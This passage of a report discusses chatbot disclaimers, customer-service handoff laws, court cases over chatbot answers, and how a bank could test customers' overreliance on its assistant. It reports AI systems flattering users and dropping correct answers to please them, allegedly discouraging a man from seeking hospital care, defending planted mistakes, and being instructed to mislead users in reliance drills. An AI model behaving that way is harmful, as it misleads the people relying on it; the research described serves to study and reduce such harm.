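Banks are a partial exception. Under the preamble, the financial sector's own rules on customer service take priority, and the new law only fills gaps. The preamble also lists provisions that don't apply to financial firms, but the list omits the articles on personal attention and telephone service. Palá Laguna (2026), in *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*, notes that the law also reforms the sector's rules, with special provisions for consumers. A Spanish bank therefore has to check both sets of rules to tell whether the three-minute standard applies to it.

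California passed a looser requirement on 28 September 2026, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. The duty applies only during regular business hours. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and certain hospital communications, among others.

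Supporters and critics disagreed mainly about how strict the time limit should be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that chatbots handle routine questions quickly and cheaply, but warned that endless automated replies can be especially harmful in urgent matters such as disputed payments. An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. The longer limit and the option of an appointment partly meet that objection, since a company no longer needs enough staff to answer everyone at the busiest time of day.

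A bill in the US Congress would go further and give consumers nationwide a right to ask for a transfer to a person, according to EPIC, a privacy group. It is still a proposal, so for now an American company's duties depend on where its customers live.

The invented bank serves customers in the UK, so neither the Spanish nor the Californian law governs its duties to them. It can still use the two time limits as targets. If 800 customers a week ask for a person, up to 40 of them could wait longer than three minutes under Spain's standard. But a time limit alone won't make the handoff useful. California's law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support, but doesn't require that the agent be able to resolve the problem. A company could take only two minutes to connect the customer with the missing sofa to someone who has no authority to open a dispute.

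## What a disclaimer is worth when a user is harmed

Suppose the bank's assistant tells the customer with the missing sofa that she is too late to dispute her £300 payment, and she drops the claim before anyone at the bank notices the mistake. If she asks the bank to repay her, it may well point to the line under the answer: "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." Courts and tribunals have decided only a few cases about what chatbots told people, and a warning helped the company in two of them.

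### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

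The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was right, so it was reasonable to rely on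 the chatbot.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he calculated Moffatt had paid and the cost at bereavement rates. (Two $10 errors in his sums made the award $20 too low.) Interest and fees brought the total payment to $812.02.

The decision doesn't mention any disclaimer on the chatbot, so it doesn't settle how much one would have helped the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms, but it never submitted the relevant part, and Rivers disregarded them. A company with a warning under every answer could argue that its customers had a reason to check. But a company that writes "please check important information" is asking customers to do what Rivers saw no reason to expect of them.

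The bank therefore shouldn't expect a link to the fact sheet to excuse a wrong charge in the answer itself.

The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court. But in *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, lawyers at Pinsent Masons say they expect courts to place the risk on the companies that use such tools, at least in disputes with consumers.

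### Two cases in which warnings helped

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The accusation was false. A Georgia court dismissed the claim in May 2025, partly because of OpenAI's disclaimers and partly because Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025). The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and never published it.

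Judge Cason found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not proved negligence or actual malice, and his claim for damages had problems. The warnings were only one of several reasons for the result. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to hold a company liable for every false statement merely because its model sometimes invents things.

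Walters had argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins every rumour with "I don't know if this is true or not". Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his objection to letting a company avoid liability with "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers". The objection is serious because a rumour can ruin someone even if everyone who repeats it adds a caveat. It was weaker in his own case because the only person known to have read the accusation didn't believe it.

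This decision does little to help the bank. Defamation concerns what other people come to believe about someone, so a warning to the reader bears directly on whether there was any harm. In a misrepresentation claim, the reader is the person harmed, and the court asks whether she was entitled to rely on the answer. Customers also reasonably expect a bank to know its own charges, whereas ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant with no special authority on a lawsuit involving Walters. Finally, Riehl checked the answer and lost nothing, while Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought two tickets.

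The warnings in Riehl's chat were also more specific to his request than the bank's general line. According to passages of the judgment quoted by AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT told him that it couldn't open the link he had sent to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. The case therefore doesn't show that "AI can make mistakes" would have been enough on its own.

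A Chinese court also counted warnings in a company's favour. According to Gowling WLG, a general-purpose assistant gave a user false information, insisted it was correct, and promised to pay him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim and held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company. It found that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by using common techniques to improve accuracy and partly by reminding users that answers might be inaccurate (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, 2026).

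The judgment is final, but it rests on Chinese rules under which providers needn't guarantee the accuracy of everything their systems generate. The court also gave weight to the reminder alongside the provider's real work on accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor quoted by Sixth Tone, likewise says companies should warn users clearly and keep improving their systems.

### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

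The closest recent case to the bank's is a May 2026 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's own website. A visitor asked whether the clinic's two directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, records two other answers in which the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

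The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. It also argued that the answers were commercially irrelevant because the public knows that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles. An operator that relies on a general warning makes essentially the same argument. The court upheld the association's claim in full.

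The judges relied on how easily the clinic had fixed the problem when they decided that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. After the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". This showed that the clinic could control what the chatbot told customers. If a bank blocks fund recommendations only after a complaint, the fix could be used as the same kind of evidence against it, although leaving the fault in place would be worse.

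The case concerned misleading advertising, so the association didn't have to find a patient who had been harmed. The court ordered the clinic to stop, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. As of June, the ruling was not final and could be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites, meaning liable for false statements however careful the companies were. Moffatt formally had to show negligence, but Rivers found Air Canada negligent even though the airline had given him no information about how its chatbot worked. Two decisions are weak support for a general rule, especially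 when one came from a small-claims tribunal and the other is open to appeal. They are still a better guide for a bank than the Walters case, because both concern a company's own chatbot answering questions about its own services.

Another German court, in Hamburg, held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false statement that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Anyone could read Grok's statement on the social network X, whereas only Riehl saw the accusation against Walters.

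### The medical suits against OpenAI

Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT, and the accounts below are their allegations. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in a recliner and discouraged him from going to hospital. In July 2025 he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. His lawyers say his doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

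The suit challenges the general warning, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Winters' lawyers call it a "small, meager label" and argue that a careful company would have restricted medical use, prominently disclosed the inaccuracies and dangers of the advice, and told users not to substitute it for a professional's.

They also allege that GPT-4o's replies included fewer disclaimers the longer Winters used it and the more he relied on it. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring, they say, it was recommending supplement doses and treatment plans. If so, the warnings became less frequent as his need for them grew. An operator can check its own assistant for this by comparing the disclaimers in customers' first conversations with those in their twentieth.

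OpenAI could reply that a better warning wouldn't have changed what he did. According to his own complaint, relatives urged him to get medical care and people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital. If they couldn't persuade him, a longer notice might not have either. But the same facts support his separate claim that the product was badly designed. He alleges that GPT-4o praised his decision to stay at home and told him that well-meaning church members didn't understand it, and a notice to see a doctor is of little use when followed by replies like those.

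Other suits make similar allegations. David Rosenthal, a man from Washington, says ChatGPT helped him choose medications and told him what doses to take before he was hospitalised with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a family blames their son's overdose on the chatbot's advice about mixing substances. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

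A judgment in one of these cases could show whether a general warning is adequate when a company knows that people use its assistant for medical questions, but a settlement would not.

### Telling users it's an AI, and telling them its limits

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal duty to inform chatbot users, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and must reach users no later than their first interaction.

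Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. The proposal would give systems already on the market more time to meet a separate duty in Article 50, to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but it didn't delay the chatbot notice. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. A bank that puts its own name on an assistant may count as the provider even if another company made the model. The invented UK bank would have to consider this if it offered the assistant to customers in the EU.

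"You're chatting with our AI assistant" would satisfy this part of Article 50, which doesn't require the bank to tell a customer that the assistant can't see her bills at other banks. Her knowing that she is talking to software also does little for the bank's defence. In the Air Canada case, both sides accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, and the tribunal still found the reliance reasonable.

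A regional court in Munich drew a similar distinction in May 2026, after Google's AI-written search summaries falsely associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. The summaries appeared under a heading that identified them as an AI overview, with a small menu that opened further information about the source (LG München I, 2026). But the judges found no warning to readers that the content might be unreliable, according to a report by Connor for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

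The Munich court also held that the AI Act didn't displace the publishers' claims under German law. It noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator in addition to their existing remedies. An operator can therefore comply fully with Article 50 and still have to pay for a wrong answer.

### What consumer law lets a company exclude

A disclaimer can help a company by changing how a reasonable user understands an answer, as it did for OpenAI in Georgia. A company may also want its disclaimer to remove a legal claim the user would otherwise have, but consumer law limits this.

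In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 sets the main limits on disclaimers. A business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. If a pharmacy's assistant carelessly gives a dangerous dose, "not medical advice" won't bar the patient's claim, although the pharmacy could still argue that the words made it unreasonable for her to follow the answer. For other losses, a term or notice doesn't bind the consumer if it is unfair, meaning that, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to her disadvantage. EU countries have similar rules under a 1993 directive.

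Under the same Act, what a business tells a consumer about its service becomes part of the contract if she takes it into account when deciding to sign up, and this can include what an AI assistant tells her. Suppose a bank's assistant says that a savings account pays 3.1%, and a customer deposits £10,000 for a year because of that. If the account pays 2.6%, she gets £50 less than she was told, and she has a good argument that the bank owes her the difference.

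However, under the Act, anything the business said on the same occasion to qualify its statement also counts. "This rate was correct on 1 March; today's rate is on the next screen" clearly qualifies the 3.1%. A court is much less certain to accept "AI can make mistakes", which applies equally to every figure and corrects none of them. Like the results of the warning trials, this is a reason for the bank to prefer specific notices.

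The FCA's rules go further for investments, where a firm may not try to exclude or restrict the duties it owes its clients under the regulatory system. If the assistant's suggestion to move £5,000 into a fund was a personal recommendation, the bank had to check that the fund was suitable, and "not financial advice" doesn't release it from that duty.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the other side's share of the fault. A company could therefore try to show that a user ignored a clear, specific notice, which would be easier if it had recorded what the user saw.

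### Who should bear the loss

One argument for disclaimers is that users can't judge how much to rely on an answer if nobody tells them its limits. An honest notice treats them as able to decide for themselves. Disclaimers may also keep help available, since a housing charity that had to pay for every mistake might close its assistant, leaving tenants with no help until a lawyer is free. The Hangzhou decision gives this second argument some support, because it requires a general-purpose provider to take reasonable care but not to insure every answer.

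Critics reply that a disclaimer often shifts the loss to people the operator knows will rely on the answer. Walters makes this point with a comparison to a gossip, and the UK advice trial supports it because most participants said they had followed the advice despite a caution. If the operator expects its warning to have little effect, the warning mainly protects the operator.

The argument about cost is weak for the bank. If the assistant makes harmful errors in 1% of its 10,000 weekly conversations, with an average loss of £40, compensating every affected customer would cost £4,000 a week. That is 40p per conversation, compared with £6 to hand a conversation to a member of staff, so the bank can afford to pay compensation and still offer the assistant. Paying would also give it more reason to prevent mistakes. If keeping the assistant's rates up to date cost £1,000 a week and halved the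 losses, the bank would save £2,000 a week in compensation, a saving it would not make if its disclaimer already protected it from paying.

The calculation is different for a free assistant that answers medical questions, because the loss from one mistake may be more than the operator can pay. Even then, a disclaimer only determines who bears the loss. The operator can reduce the loss itself by limiting the riskiest answers and connecting people to a doctor.

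British courts have upheld some disclaimers and rejected others. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963, an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The bank had given its opinion "without responsibility", so the claim failed. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, decided in 1989, a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed that the chimneys had lost their support. He had disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it wasn't reasonable to let him rely on the disclaimer. He knew she would probably rely on his valuation, and a second survey would have been costly for someone like her.

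A customer asking a bank's assistant about a charge resembles the house buyer more than the advertising agency, because she is a consumer and the bank expects her to use the answer. But she can often check a charge for free in less than a minute, which helps the bank's case if the bank gave her a reason to check and showed her where to look. If the assistant told her she was too late to dispute a payment, she would have had to find and understand the dispute rules herself to check that answer.

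### What the bank's own figures could prove

The surveyor's disclaimer failed partly because he knew how buyers behaved. Similarly, the bank knows from its audit that customers act on about 60% of the assistant's recommendations. A customer who sues may be able to obtain that figure, and the bank would then struggle to argue that its label made her reliance unreasonable or impossible to foresee.

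OpenAI already faces a version of this argument. Winters' lawyers cite its acknowledgement that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice, along with its published remarks about the need for more research on overreliance and medical uses. The 230 million is weaker evidence than the bank's 60%, which counted people who moved their money. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, OpenAI's data show that about a quarter of weekly users send a health-related prompt. Someone who asks what a normal blood pressure is may do nothing with the answer.

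An operator probably doesn't reduce its legal risk by choosing not to measure reliance. Negligence claims often depend on what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and published trials already show that people act on this kind of advice. Without an audit, the bank would also have less evidence that it took care, and DLA Piper suggests that testing, monitoring and auditing chatbots may help protect companies.

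The data can also help the bank on causation. In the earlier comparison, 25% of customers who received only information made the same kind of change as those who received a recommendation. So some of the customers who blame the assistant for their losses would have made the same decision anyway. This wouldn't defeat a particular customer's claim if her chat shows she had planned to leave her savings alone.

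How the bank uses the figures may matter more than the figures themselves. After it allowed suggestions about savings accounts, customers were still acting on about 420 out-of-scope recommendations a week. If the bank takes four weeks to change the assistant's replies after learning this, customers will have acted on about 1,680 more. If it takes six months, they will have acted on nearly 11,000, and the audit will be evidence that the bank knew. The bank should record the date of each finding, who decided what to do about it and when the change took effect. It should also switch off the riskiest answers at once if the full repair will take longer.

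## Test whether the label and the reliance match

The bank has rewritten its label and notice, changed the assistant's replies and set rules for handing customers over. It based the wording mostly on experiments about quizzes, used cars and medical cases, so it still has to find out whether the wording works on its own customers. A controlled test can show this because it keeps the answers the same and changes only the words around them. If the bank only repeats the log audit and finds that customers act on fewer wrong answers next month, the notice may have helped them, or the assistant's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

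### Setting up the test

The bank recruits people who resemble its customers and randomly assigns each to one of three groups. One group sees the assistant's answers with no notice, another sees "AI can make mistakes" below each answer, and the third sees a specific notice. To test scope labels, the bank would vary the label and keep the notice the same. The sample should include people who rarely use AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which consumers who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, although nobody has yet studied whether they also rely on it more.

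If the bank asks participants whether an answer is correct, they will look for mistakes, which customers rarely do. It should give them a task to complete instead. For example, they could be told that they have £2,000 and a £900 bill due in four months, and be asked to choose an account. The more money they have left after charges, the larger their bonus. In the trial of reminders by Bo and colleagues, bonuses for correct answers could raise a participant's pay by up to 20%.

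Each participant sees four kinds of answer:

| | Sound answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | The current charge for early withdrawal | Last year's lower charge |
| **Out of scope** | Pay off a card at 19% before investing | Put money needed in six months into a fund |

Following either answer in the bottom row is out-of-scope reliance, but it is overreliance only if the answer is faulty. The bank prepares a sound and a faulty version of every answer and picks one at random for each participant, so that the faulty answers don't all go with the hardest questions. The faulty versions should copy mistakes that reviewers found in real conversations. A few extra questions with correct answers will keep participants from concluding that the assistant is wrong half the time.

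Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately, and distinguishing attempted from successful verification. For the outdated charge, participants rely on the answer if they choose the account that the wrong figure favours. They attempt to verify it if they open the fact sheet or search elsewhere, and they succeed if they can then state the correct charge. To measure scepticism, the bank can ask participants how likely the answer was to contain a mistake, but only after they have chosen an account, because the question would prompt them to check.

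Suppose 100 people see the outdated charge with a specific notice. Of these, 60 doubt the charge, 50 open the fact sheet, and only 20 find the correct charge. The notice has made people check, but the fact sheet is too hard to use, so stronger wording in the notice wouldn't help much.

The bank must also decide whether to ask participants for their own answer before showing them the assistant's. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Bo and colleagues argue that without this step, paid participants have little reason to engage with the question, which makes overreliance look higher than it is. But a customer often asks the assistant because she has no answer of her own. The bank could ask half of each group to answer first and compare the two halves.

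A test that compares people's choices before and after they see an answer also needs some people who choose twice without seeing one. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, lacked such a group. The investors who had started with the poorest returns for their risk improved most after seeing AI advice, but some of them might have improved just by taking a second look. The experiment did show that investors were responding to what the advice contained, because they moved towards the recommendation they had seen and not towards one that a different model had produced.

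### Keeping real customers out of harm

The bank can start testing without human participants. *Finbot* (2026), a demonstration of a payment-support assistant, uses AI models as customers and synthetic data, and involves no real payments. This kind of test can uncover answers that would lead to fees or missed disputes, but it can't measure how far people rely on the assistant.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose planting mistakes in the AI advice that an organisation's staff receive, much as companies send their employees fake scam emails. Instructing the model is often enough to produce these mistakes. When the researchers told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, it matched a physical sign to the wrong heart condition, although it usually got that question right.

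Investigators first assess the risk of a drill. The more urgent, open-ended or irreversible the decisions are, the stronger the case for a separate test environment, even though people may behave less naturally there. Investigators should be able to stop a drill before it does serious harm. Afterwards, they correct any mistake that someone acted on and debrief participants, partly to keep them from rejecting good advice in future.

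A bank could run such a drill in a training copy of its system, for the staff who read the assistant's handoff notes. It shouldn't plant mistakes in customers' chats, because customers haven't agreed to it and can move real money within a minute. It should put the faulty answers in the test with invented accounts instead. Participants should agree beforehand that the bank may withhold some details until the end. The bank should then tell them which answers were wrong and give the right ones, since some participants may have accounts there.

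With real customers, the bank can randomly vary the notice on answers it believes are correct and count how many people open the fact sheet or complete the transfer. If an answer turns out to be wrong, reviewers should correct it with the customer immediately, as in the audit.

### When less overreliance is not an improvement

These are invented results for the in-scope questions:

| Notice | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
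|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| General warning | 74% | 52% | 22 points |
| Specific notice | 83% | 45% | 38 points |

The gap is the difference between the first two figures, and it measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The general warning reduced overreliance by 8 points, but people also followed 11 points fewer of the correct answers, so the gap shrank. The warning would therefore seem successful if only the wrong answers were counted, even though it reduced reliance without helping people choose which answers to follow. The results would have been the same if participants had ignored 13% of all answers at random, since 0.87 × 85% is 74% and 0.87 × 60% is 52%.

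As with expressions of doubt, the downside is larger in ordinary use, where most answers are correct. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, the general warning would stop customers from following 4 wrong answers and about 105 correct ones. It would be worth showing only if following a wrong answer did customers about 26 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one. The specific notice would stop them from following 7 or 8 wrong answers and 19 correct ones, so following a wrong answer would have to do only about 2.5 times as much harm for the notice to be worth showing.

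A single combined score can hide whether people have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as it did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

### How many people the test needs

To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size expected. For a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45%, the formula gives

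7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170.

The bank therefore needs about 170 people in each group, or 510 in all, if each person sees one wrong in-scope answer. Detecting the general warning's smaller effect, a drop from 60% to 52%, would take about 600 people per group.

Even 170 people per group is too few to compare the gaps, because each gap combines two uncertain percentages. At that size, the 13-point improvement from the specific notice would have a margin of error of about 13 points. To have the same 80% chance of detecting it, the bank would need about 350 people per group, or 1,050 in total, assuming each person sees one correct and one wrong answer and treats them independently. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited an average of 309 people in total, and almost all used laypeople or paid online workers. A bank that can't recruit 1,050 people could drop the general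 warning from the test and run it with 700.

### Published measures of appropriate reliance

If participants choose before they see the answer, the bank can use the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues propose:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first choice was wrong and the advice correct

relative self-reliance = correct first choices kept / cases where the first choice was correct and the advice wrong

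Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using AI predictions that were wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and kept their correct first choice in 71.9%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. The small drop in the second figure could easily be chance, so the highlighting seems to have helped people accept corrections without making them much easier to mislead.

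Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their participants didn't meet that standard. It may also be the wrong standard for a bank, because the bank's assistant could answer almost every question about charges better than customers could and still mislead them on a few.

The ratios count a mistake that costs 50p the same as one that costs £300. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss from mistakes and separates two causes of that loss. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it the right number of times but on the wrong occasions.

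Suppose 100 customers each choose one of two accounts, and the assistant suggests the other. It is right for 70 of them, and a correct final choice is worth £10. If everyone followed the assistant, the customers would gain £700. If they used the information on the screen perfectly, they would follow the 70 correct suggestions, keep their own choice in the other 30 cases, and gain £1,000. Using their own judgement can therefore gain them at most £300 more than always following the assistant.

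In fact, 80 customers follow the assistant, including 60 of the 70 who should and 20 of the 30 who shouldn't. Seventy end up with the right account, worth £700. If 80 had still followed it, but including all 70 who should, 90 would have ended up with the right account, worth £900. So £100 of the £300 shortfall from the £1,000 maximum comes from following too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other £200 comes from following the wrong suggestions, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the possible gain, which gives 0.33 and 0.67. This bank should put more effort into helping customers recognise bad suggestions than into making them follow fewer.

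Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school logic questions. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that alone hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that their own judgement could add almost nothing. A bank's test would have the same flaw if participants couldn't catch a wrong answer, so they need access to the fact sheet.

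The main difficulty is working out the best possible result. When every question is different, researchers have to estimate it, and the estimate can be too high. A bank that has prepared the questions and knows what each choice is worth can work it out more easily.

### Signs of overreliance in what people do

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how 77 people used a chatbot in an experiment with planted misinformation. Blanchard and colleagues describe the same experiment. A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers had told the model to defend its mistakes if anyone questioned them.

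In the trip task, the people who overrelied most typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who relied least pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the survival equipment ranking quiz, heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and finished the ranking themselves. Some people read the task carefully at the start or edited particular words, while others scrolled quickly to a familiar spot and pasted a long block.

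In the fifth pattern, participants doubted the chatbot's answer and questioned the chatbot about it, but its replies persuaded them to accept the answer. The bank's test should therefore count asking the assistant "Are you sure?" separately from opening the fact sheet.

Liu and colleagues found each pattern in only one or two of the tasks, and the hesitation pattern in nine people. Participants also had 15 minutes per task and little at stake, so some may have pasted whole paragraphs to save time. The researchers say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

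Bank customers rarely paste paragraphs, but they may open the transfer screen seconds after a reply and enter the amount it mentioned. The bank can check in its test whether customers who do this also follow more wrong answers. If they do, the bank could show the specific notice on the transfer screen at that moment. It shouldn't treat the behaviour as proof that a customer is careless, since she may have read the fact sheet the day before.

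### What to watch after launch

A test covers only the questions the bank thought of. After launch, it should track four other things every week:

| Measure | What the bank counts | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope recommendations | Replies in 500 random conversations that favour an excluded step | Rare recommendations that do great harm |
| Repeat contacts | Customers who return with the same problem within seven days | Customers who believe a wrong answer and have no reason to return |
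| Complaints | Complaints by topic and by the date of the reply | Mistakes that customers notice months later or never |
| Late transfers | Handoffs after a customer has repeated a question or acted on a wrong answer | Customers who gave up before reaching anyone |

The first count needs a firm rule for replies that recommend a fund but also tell the customer to see an adviser. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) counts a financial recommendation even when it comes with a general disclaimer, because the user has still received the recommendation. If reviewers now find recommendations in 8 of 500 conversations, down from 39, the weekly total has probably fallen from about 780 to between 80 and 310.

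The bank can also count how often customers check or challenge answers, as Biswas and Lin did in public chat logs. A sudden rise in challenges about one account may mean the assistant is using an outdated document or refusing too much. Biswas and Lin's findings support that second explanation, since when people were looking for information, refusals were linked more to challenges than to requests for evidence. Their logs didn't show whether users clicked on sources, but the bank can record clicks in its own app.

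Savings suggestions need a longer follow-up. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether users achieved what they wanted, which may take weeks to find out. The bank could check whether customers later needed the money they had locked away. It should compare groups of customers, because luck affects single cases.

### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Customers rate an answer before they know whether it was right, and they may prefer a wrong answer that pleases them to a correct one that doesn't. In a test conversation that Deng and colleagues ran, a simulated client asked which product a bank had offered to protect an oil producer against falling prices. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that it was probably a put option, which gives the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. The client wasn't convinced, so the model replaced this answer with "an oil-price hedging derivative".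 That satisfied the client, although it left out the most important part of the original answer.

Ratings can fall as customers become more careful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less trust in the AI and less intention to rely on it, while people who used the AI's explanations reported more of both. A bank that replaced a persuasive paragraph with a link to the fact sheet might therefore see its ratings drop while its customers made better choices. Satisfaction ratings are still useful for spotting a rude or confusing assistant, but the bank shouldn't use them to choose between notices.

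### When to reword, narrow or widen

The bank should set its rules before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick a measure because it favours the design they prefer. The first rule should be that the bank immediately stops the assistant from giving any recommendations the bank isn't allowed to give, whatever the test shows.

Rewording is the right response when the answers are mostly sound but customers misunderstand the scope or don't know what to check. The bank might adopt a new notice if the gap grows by at least 10 points and the share of correct answers people follow falls by no more than 5 points. In the invented results, the specific notice meets both conditions, since the gap grows by 13 points and the share falls by 2, while the general warning meets neither.

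If even the best notice leaves customers worse off, the bank should narrow what the assistant does. Suppose 5% of its answers about early-withdrawal charges are wrong. A customer who follows a wrong answer loses £200, and one who follows a correct answer saves time worth £4. With the specific notice, customers follow 45% of wrong answers and 83% of correct ones, so 1,000 answers would cost them 50 × 0.45 × £200, or £4,500, and save them 950 × 0.83 × £4, or about £3,150. The assistant should stop answering these questions and link to the table of charges. If the bank later cut the error rate to 2%, the loss would fall to £1,800 and the saving would rise to about £3,250, so the assistant could start answering them again.

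Narrowing what the assistant does is also the answer when a new label barely changes how much users rely on it outside its stated scope. If 58% of participants follow a recommendation to buy the fund under the old label and 55% do under the new one, the bank has to remove the recommendation from the assistant's replies.

Widening the label makes sense when customers keep asking for a kind of help, the assistant gives it well, and the bank can meet an adviser's duties. High reliance alone isn't a reason to widen it, since customers also rely on bad recommendations. To let the assistant recommend funds, the bank would need the right permission, a check that each recommendation suits the customer where the rules require one, and money set aside for compensation.

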